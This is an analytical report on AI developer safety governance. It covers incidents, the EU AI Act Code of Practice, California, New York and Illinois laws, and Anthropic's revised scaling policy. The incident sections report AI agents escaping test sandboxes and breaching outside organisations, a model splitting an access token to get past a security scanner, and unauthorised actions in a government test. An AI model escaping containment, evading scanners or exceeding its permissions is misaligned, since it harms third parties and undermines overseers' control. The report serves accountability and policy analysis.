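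Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence that they were on the real internet in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly. A regulator who had finished investigating in July would have recorded only part of the explanation. The revised account doesn't excuse management, though, because Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

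### Irregular's other customers and the Medicare portal

Irregular was also involved in cases at Meta and Google. In Meta's case, a model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The outlet had earlier described the pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and it sees the problem as lying in the supply chain for AI testing.

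Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* places the cases among "emerging categories of security incidents", though an internet connection left open by mistake is hardly new. Irregular also argued that existing monitoring tools work poorly on evaluation logs, because a hacking test sets off alarms even when it goes to plan, and that there is too much traffic for people to review by hand. The Record noted that Irregular nevertheless pointed to a significant expansion of manual review. It also quoted Zack Korman, chief executive of another security company, who called the statement "full of excuses". The point about false alarms is fair and may also explain the decision at OpenAI on 27 June.

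The last case concerns how quickly a company tells the people it has affected. On 18 June an OpenAI model accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event and between ten and forty days after learning of it. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic notified its contractor and the organisations it could reach within three days of finding the first breaches. Hugging Face, however, unlike the Australian government, had already gone public. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists events on 17 and 26 June but doesn't mention the portal, perhaps because it covered only the Hugging Face breach, or because OpenAI had not yet learned of the access.

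| Case | Immediate cause | Organisational factor alleged | Who alleges it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Agents escaped a sandbox through unknown software flaws | Weak escalation of warnings; existing monitors left off these tests | OpenAI | Compulsory monitoring of tests; clearer rules on who can stop one; stricter isolation |
| Four breaches (Anthropic) | Open internet connection in a contractor's test environment | A single layer of defence; little attention to contractors' tests | Anthropic | Software that blocks escapes; required practices for contractors |
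| Meta and Google cases | Tests involving Irregular | Reliance on a shared contractor | The Next Web | More manual review at Irregular |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Model accessed the portal on 18 June | Slow detection and slow reporting | No named source; the dates suggest it | Report to the Australian government |

### From incidents to culture

The table is weaker evidence of a poor safety culture among AI developers in general than it appears, because the cases are not fully independent. Anthropic's four breaches and those at Meta and Google all involve one contractor, Irregular, so a single bad habit there could account for much of the resemblance. As evidence about the industry, the breaches at these three developers are worth closer to one case than three. But a shared supplier can't explain the Hugging Face breach, because the sandbox there was OpenAI's own. Developers that use a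 supplier also still have to decide how closely to check it.

Another possibility is that nobody yet knows how to test such capable agents safely. The agents at OpenAI got out through flaws that even the software's manufacturer hadn't known about, and a well-run company might also have failed to contain them. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute sells no models, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. But immature technique is a much worse explanation for failures that existing techniques could have prevented, such as leaving monitors off, losing track of a warning or not checking an internet connection.

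The evidence for shared competitive pressure is mostly indirect. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. OpenAI said that the scale of its training made it difficult to ensure that every task was solvable in the intended way. At both companies the work seems to have grown faster than the checking, as it would under production pressure, but neither mentions a deadline or a rival's release. Anthropic also acted against the problem in April, rather than normalising deviance, by freezing changes to these environments for about a month and flagging over 10% of them for repair.

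Differences in how hard companies have looked for incidents also distort comparisons between them. The first three Anthropic incidents took place in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A developer with the same rate that reviewed only 5,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding nothing, and would then appear to have the better record. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about companies that haven't searched. Disclosure isn't a reliable sign of good conduct either, since OpenAI came forward only after its victim had.

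Despite these doubts, the companies' own documents support two findings about particular practices. OpenAI failed to pass warnings to the people who could act on them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used weaker monitoring for hacking tests than for other work. Calling these practices a "culture" would require evidence that the same habits affect other decisions, such as when to release a model, and the incident reports contain very little about those decisions.

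### Official inquiries

Public authorities could obtain that evidence because they can demand documents that a company would rather not publish. In August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can cover the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June, but issuing one is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

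Members of Congress have had to rely on letters. In August a group led by Representative Greg Casar sent Anthropic questions, and in a follow-up of 2 September Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of them. He observed that nothing in its reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones.

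His other unanswered questions are close to those that an investigator of the organisation would ask first. They include whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the risk, when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. If nobody was responsible for the logs, Anthropic and Irregular had each assumed that the other was watching. If somebody was, there may have been more logs than one person could read, and the remedy would be more staff and money rather than assigning someone the job.

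## What do laws now require of an AI developer's management?

After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, Representative Casar asked the company who was responsible for reviewing network logs. European rules call for developers to settle such questions beforehand. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter details who at the company should do what. American state laws let developers decide most of that, but they require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they publish.

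### Four responsibilities

The chapter covers "systemic risks", chiefly that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, could manipulate people on a large scale, or could escape human control. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for these risks into four parts:

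- Oversight belongs to the board. A specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee, watches over the company's whole process for managing the risks, though another suitable independent body can do this instead.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents, and they make managers under them responsible for particular areas.
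- Support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments, belongs to at least one executive who does not run research, product development or any other core activity that may create the risks. This could be a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate. It belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors to help.

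A developer that assigns responsibilities this way is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. Other arrangements may also be acceptable, because the underlying duty is only to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company. But a developer that departs from the model must justify its own arrangement.

The executive who monitors the risks can't also run research or product because that person would be checking their own work. A head of research succeeds by producing better models, and an unfavorable risk assessment delays them. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, faced a similar conflict the evening before the *Challenger* launch. If different executives hold the two jobs, they have to disagree openly, and the board is more likely to hear about it.

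The head of research is still responsible for the risks. This is probably better than making only a risk officer responsible, which could let researchers treat safety as another department's problem.

This design closely follows the three-lines model, a standard scheme for controlling risk in banks and other large companies. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. The first line is the managers who take risks in the course of business and must control them. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. The Code's ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to these lines, with the board's oversight above them.

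The model has a mixed record. The British parliamentary commission on banking, whose 2013 report led to the Senior Managers Regime, thought the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff often lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. AI developers could easily have the same trouble, since a risk officer may have to overrule researchers whom competitors would like to hire. Britain responded by letting regulators act against named managers. The Code gives regulators no such power, and its Measure 8.1 binds only the company.

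OpenAI's experience suggests that much can go wrong under such a measure. OpenAI has signed the Code, and according to METR, signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025. A year later, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was still promising to clarify who must respond when agents misbehave. This doesn't prove that it broke Measure 8.1. It may have had a good chart of executives' and committees' responsibilities, which would probably satisfy EU regulators, while the on-call staff on 27 June had no clear instructions.

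### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires a developer's governing bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information, and computing power. Computing power matters more here than in most industries because testing a model uses the same scarce chips as training the next one. This oversight should make a board aware of thin safety staffing of the sort that the Rogers Commission found at NASA.

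The measure sets no minimum budget or staffing ratio, so compliance depends on what counts as "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice or something better. They define best practice as what providers of such models accept as working best, which gives the companies considerable influence over the standard they must meet. If every developer underspent on safety, a regulator would have to show that the whole industry's practice was inadequate, as the court found in the 1932 case about tugboat radios.

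Measure 8.3 is the nearest thing in AI regulation to Norway's duty to encourage a sound safety culture. Developers have to "promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
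2. People can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and understand the safety framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
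6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The seven indicators are examples rather than duties, so a developer that never surveys its staff has not broken the Code for that reason alone. The drafting makes this fairly clear, because the indicators follow the words "examples of" and end with "and/or". The four kinds of resources in Measure 8.2 are compulsory, because they follow the word "including", and under the chapter's glossary a list after that word is a minimum. Not retaliating against whistleblowers is also only an example here, although a separate EU directive protects many of them.

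Some indicators would also be harder than others to meet for a developer that did not care about safety. It could meet the sixth with one email a year, and largely meet the first with a presentation from the chief executive. The third would be much harder, because the developer might have to stop paying its risk assessors bonuses that depend on a launch. A regulator with time to look into only one or two indicators should start with the third.

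METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a helpful template for the document that a developer might produce to comply. It is written from the point of view of a hypothetical company and has headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

### A head of research with two jobs

Suppose a large developer signs the Code. Its head of research runs all training and also approves the risk assessment for each new model. The eight specialists who write the assessments report to her. The board's audit committee has so far looked only at the accounts.

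She is a proper owner of the risks because her work creates them. But the developer has nobody to monitor them, since the only executive who supervises risk assessments also runs research. It therefore loses the presumption of compliance. It can still try to persuade the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, that its responsibilities are clear and suitable. That would be hard, because the developer has adopted the one combination that the drafters specifically ruled out.

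The simplest remedy is to have the eight specialists report to another executive. A chief risk officer would be the natural choice, but the measure would also permit the general counsel or the finance chief, who may know very little about AI. The board would have to give its audit committee responsibility for systemic risk, or create a new committee. Someone outside both departments would have to report to that committee on whether the process works. Under Measure 8.2, the specialists would also need their own allocation of computing power. Otherwise, the head of research could still delay their tests by keeping the chips for training.

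Measure 8.1 doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so the head of research might still decide when to release a model. A developer must judge the risks acceptable before it puts a model on the market, and if they aren't, it must reduce them and assess them again. But Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who makes that judgement. If the risk officer objects and the chief executive sides with research, the company has still complied with Measure 8.1, though it has created a record of the disagreement that the board's committee can request.

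If the developer were a small or medium-sized company, it could probably leave things as they were, because the chapter would then require only that an executive be assigned the task of monitoring. That executive could also run research. This is reasonable for a company with six managers, but less reassuring if a very small company ever builds a very dangerous model.

### What has to follow a serious incident

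In addition to Measures 8.1 to 8.3, which apply at all times, Commitment 9 requires the developer to report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

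The first report covers what happened, whom it harmed and what the developer is doing about it. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The chapter notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The root-cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failure of the developer's "systemic risk mitigations". Samwald and colleagues define those mitigations to include governance measures, among them everything in Measures 8.1 to 8.3. On a literal reading, a developer would have to disclose that warnings failed to reach the right person because nobody knew who was in charge. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach covered the agents thoroughly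 but gave hardly any explanation of the managers' role, so such an analysis would have filled a large gap. A company's lawyers might argue that a confused chain of command did not contribute to any particular output, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that.

The Code requires less for near misses than for serious incidents. A developer doesn't have to report near misses on their own, but it has to consider them when it identifies risks, and its final report on a serious incident has to include any pattern of near misses connected to it. A near miss that suggests the risks are no longer acceptable should also prompt a review of the whole safety framework, including whether the company has followed it and, if not, why. Otherwise the developer has to conduct this review every year. An incident can therefore lead to a review of the organisation, but the developer conducts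 that review itself.

### How binding the Code is

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

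It is less clear what Meta has to show, because the Act itself concentrates on assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting models from theft. According to METR's comparison of the rules, the Code adds internal governance. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it manages the risks well without a board risk committee, which the Act doesn't mention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence what people expect of AI developers worldwide. If it does, that argument would become harder to make over time.

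The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to a model or have one recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would put pressure on a developer much as the Federal Reserve's asset cap did on Wells Fargo.

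The AI Office's power to demand information may be its most useful one for questions about management. The Code requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show them to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask who decided to release a model and what the risk officer thought of that decision. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office would bring a case over poor risk culture alone, which would be much harder than bringing one over a missed deadline.

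### What the American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a developer from avoiding these duties by splitting itself up. But a laboratory that had raised billions and sold nothing would fall below the revenue threshold, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending would have covered it.

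SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, those in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten subjects. Only one concerns how management is organised, and it requires "internal governance practices" meant to ensure that the company does the rest. The developer in the example above would comply if its framework stated that its head of research approves every risk assessment and she did so.

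SB 53 therefore makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a framework states that an independent committee reviews every release, skipping the committee once could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can delete the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, though explaining the change may be embarrassing. Both the penalty and the public explanation give a cautious developer reason to keep its framework vague. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework.

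One provision does involve directors directly. Large developers must give staff who deal with critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing doesn't see the accusation. This is a sensible remedy for structural secrecy, but a quarter is a long time when agents can break out of a test in a day. It also works only if somebody decides to report a concern, and the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board may well not have thought of it as a catastrophic risk.

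New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, both follow California's law closely. In the text published by the New York State Senate, legislators repeated almost word for word California's statement that they intended "to create more transparency". According to METR, New York requires a more detailed framework than California does. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so unlike most American agencies, it has experience questioning companies about how they manage risk.

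Law firms disagree about how consistent these laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the duties of management better, because a developer could probably use one framework in all three states and would mostly have to track different deadlines, forms and agencies.

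| Law | Who is covered | Duties on management | First incident report | Audits | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions | For signatories: four separate responsibilities, resources, risk culture | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Internal assurance; external where appropriate | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
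| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance; quarterly report of staff concerns to directors | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | Similar to California's | January 2027 |
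| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Independent audit every year | Similar to California's, with a separate level for repeat violations | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | None | None | Optional for developers | Auditors can lose their designation or registration | Criteria due by January 2028; compulsory registration January 2029 |

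The American penalties are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. For the smallest developer that California counts as large, $1 million is about eighteen hours' revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and no company wants a state attorney general to sue it, but a fine on this scale won't persuade an executive to delay a valuable model. None of the three laws gives an agency routine power to delay a release. Illinois comes closest by requiring large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, but the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

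### Short deadlines for rare events

A deadline of 72 hours sounds much stricter than one of 15 days, but the definition of a reportable incident matters more. SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which has to be one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
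- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't obviously fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests damage near $1 billion. The remaining category is deception, but OpenAI could argue that its agents had exploited software flaws rather than deceived anyone, or that they were in a test designed to provoke hacking. The earlier model that split an access token in two to get past a security scanner fits this category better, though a lawyer could still dispute whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

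The Code is broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report, and the Code's examples include cyberattacks. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. If the breach qualified, the first report was due by 25 July. The public might not know whether OpenAI sent one, because the AI Office must keep such information confidential.

When New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, developers will have to report faster, but there won't be many more reports because the laws target the same risks as California's. The deadlines also start only once the developer knows about an incident. In New York, the deadline runs from the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI didn't learn until August that a model had accessed the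 Australian Medicare portal, and none of these laws' deadlines would have made it look sooner.

A regulator in California will thus hear about very few events, and mostly after people have been hurt. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to find systemic deficiencies early. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these might mention smaller incidents. But developers decide what goes into the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

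### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can set conditions, such as keeping the documents on its premises.

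The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. It must also explain any material departure, recommend a correction and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

As METR points out, this is an audit of procedure, so the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Still, the auditor has to find out what people did as well as what they wrote, which seemed to matter in California's workplace inspections. The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part of the audit. An experienced auditor would probably object to a head of research approving her own department's risk assessments, even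 if the framework allows it.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, a state agency must work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under AB 1405, starting in January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. These auditors can't audit their own work, and nobody who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous twelve months can take part (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

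The main incentive to hire an auditor in California was much stronger in an early version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. If a developer's model had a certificate from an approved private body and someone sued over an injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This protection was similar to the liability cap that Kierans and colleagues suggested, but weaker. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

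Dropping the presumption was probably right while nobody knows how good the auditors will be, since a lenient auditor could have shielded a careless developer from claims by people it harmed. But it means California is preparing to vet auditors that frontier developers don't have to use. For now, most of the auditors' compulsory work will come from Illinois. The two states' systems may fit together, because under SB 813 the agency must let one audit satisfy several similar requirements where practicable.

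### Congress and pre-emption

A federal law could replace all of these state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In September 2026 MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that federal legislation was still stalled, even though Newsom and the major AI companies were asking for national standards.

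Companies and safety advocates can both support a national standard but want very different ones. If Congress adopted something like SB 53 and barred the states from going further, developers would still have to follow their own frameworks, but Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit was due. If Congress barred state rules without replacing them, American law would no longer require developers to follow those frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident reporting system, but only if that system is about as strict as California's or stricter.

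Pre-emption would not affect European law. An American developer that offers its most capable models in the EU would still have to comply with the AI Act, and if it had signed the Code, it would still have to keep the executive who monitors its risks separate from the one who runs its research. Companies usually have a single head of research, so a European rule about reporting lines is likely to change how the developer is organised in the United States too.

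## Do management's voluntary commitments hold when they become costly?

Current laws largely leave the most expensive safety decisions, such as stopping a training run or withholding a finished model, to developers. Developers have made public promises about these decisions since 2023, but such promises are easy to keep while the dangers they cover are years away. The evidence about management commitment comes from what managers did when keeping a promise would have meant losing time or money.

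### What makes a commitment credible

Managers who care only about money will keep a voluntary commitment when they expect breaking it to cost more than keeping it. Suppose keeping it means a delay that costs *c*. Breaking it costs *L* in lost customers, staff and trust, but only if outsiders notice, which happens with probability *q*. These managers will then keep the commitment when *c* < *qL*. In an invented example where the delay costs $3 billion and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing a breach, they will keep it only if being caught would cost more than $15 billion. Managers who care about safety for its own sake will accept a larger loss, but outsiders can't see how much larger until the commitment becomes costly to keep.

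A credible commitment therefore needs a specific trigger that the company can't easily deny has been met, a named decision-maker whom others can hold responsible, real consequences for breaking it, and someone outside the company who can tell if it has been broken. "We will not release unsafe models" has none of these. A developer could instead promise that if a model helps novices complete half of a fixed set of laboratory tasks, the chief executive will withhold it until an outside reviewer publishes a favourable report. That would be much more credible, but it might still be a bad promise, because the tasks could measure the wrong thing.

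### Who decides at the three developers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether to approve each report and any development or release plans that depend on it.

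The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, receive the report after it has been approved, along with the criticisms that staff made of it. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks plays "a major role" in its case for going ahead. This is a sensible exception, since a company in a race will find that argument tempting. But the policy leaves questions of interpretation, such as what counts as a major role, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the report.

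Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

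The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A commenter on the company's 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The Trust has since gained powers, but it still has no general veto over releases or changes to the policy.

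The arrangements in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework look similar. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal councils rather than a named individual, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

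METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and finds that nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting its development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both kinds at the time. OpenAI's policy barred it from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, though the company itself judges what counts as sufficient. At the "Critical" level, the policy also required safeguards during development.

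California's SB 53 seems to add a penalty for breaking voluntary commitments, because it requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. However, Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If the policy contains a promise that the legal document omits, the only penalty for breaking it may be damage to Anthropic's reputation.

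### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's original policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, each time a model passed a new threshold of dangerous capability. In 2023 the company said that this system "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The pledge was never absolute. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures while the company finished the required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also point to an escape clause. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", but the second extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

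Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pledge to pause. It also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model moved into the second category. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and introduced the risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding".

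The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

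Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation the company fears most and the one in which it would lose the most by pausing. An update in April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This freedom helps managers who already want to pause, but it puts no pressure on those who don't.

The trigger is hard to pin down too. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective computing, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in a year. In July Anthropic clarified that AI's contribution doesn't count under the second test if overall progress stays level. If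 progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI systems doubled it back to where it was, Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answers

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could prove neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

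Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is more specific in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) about what keeping the commitments would have required. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Either would make *c* in the earlier calculation very large.

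Karnofsky also argues that stricter promises aren't always better. If a commitment demands great effort for little safety, he says, staff may follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and people across the company may come to resent safety work. He thinks Anthropic's security pledges may have shifted effort from many duller improvements to preventing model theft. A developer that must stop when its model reaches a threshold also has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't reached it, which can distort the developer's judgement. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's reasons.

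The old policy did change behaviour when complying took moderate effort. According to Karnofsky, it got many departments to cooperate on filters that block attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes that Anthropic would otherwise have achieved less. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He has an interest in defending the policy's record, but his account is plausible because making the filters work required help from busy teams with other priorities.

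Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite and later warmed to it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have attracted much more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the danger. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. If no company can realistically act alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability.

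They came round mainly because of the risk reports and the public list of safety goals, which they think make the company more transparent and help compensate for the lost pledge. Both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, though. They also thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, or keep it and later invoke the escape clause. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it won't keep. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it implies that the old promise was not credible. Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the thresholds at which it would have been hard to keep, so it never had to break it.

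The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, whereas it now has no duty to wait unless it has evidence about its competitors. Barkett and colleagues described a similar reversal at NASA before *Challenger*, and they suggested checking whether changes to a safety framework follow new safety findings or competitive events. Anthropic's rewrite followed both a safety finding, that tests give ambiguous results, and a fear of falling behind competitors, though the company didn't cite any particular rival's release.

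### Have all three developers retreated?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years. It doesn't list the cases or name the companies, which are presumably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its wording could cover anything from abandoning a pledge to interpreting it loosely.

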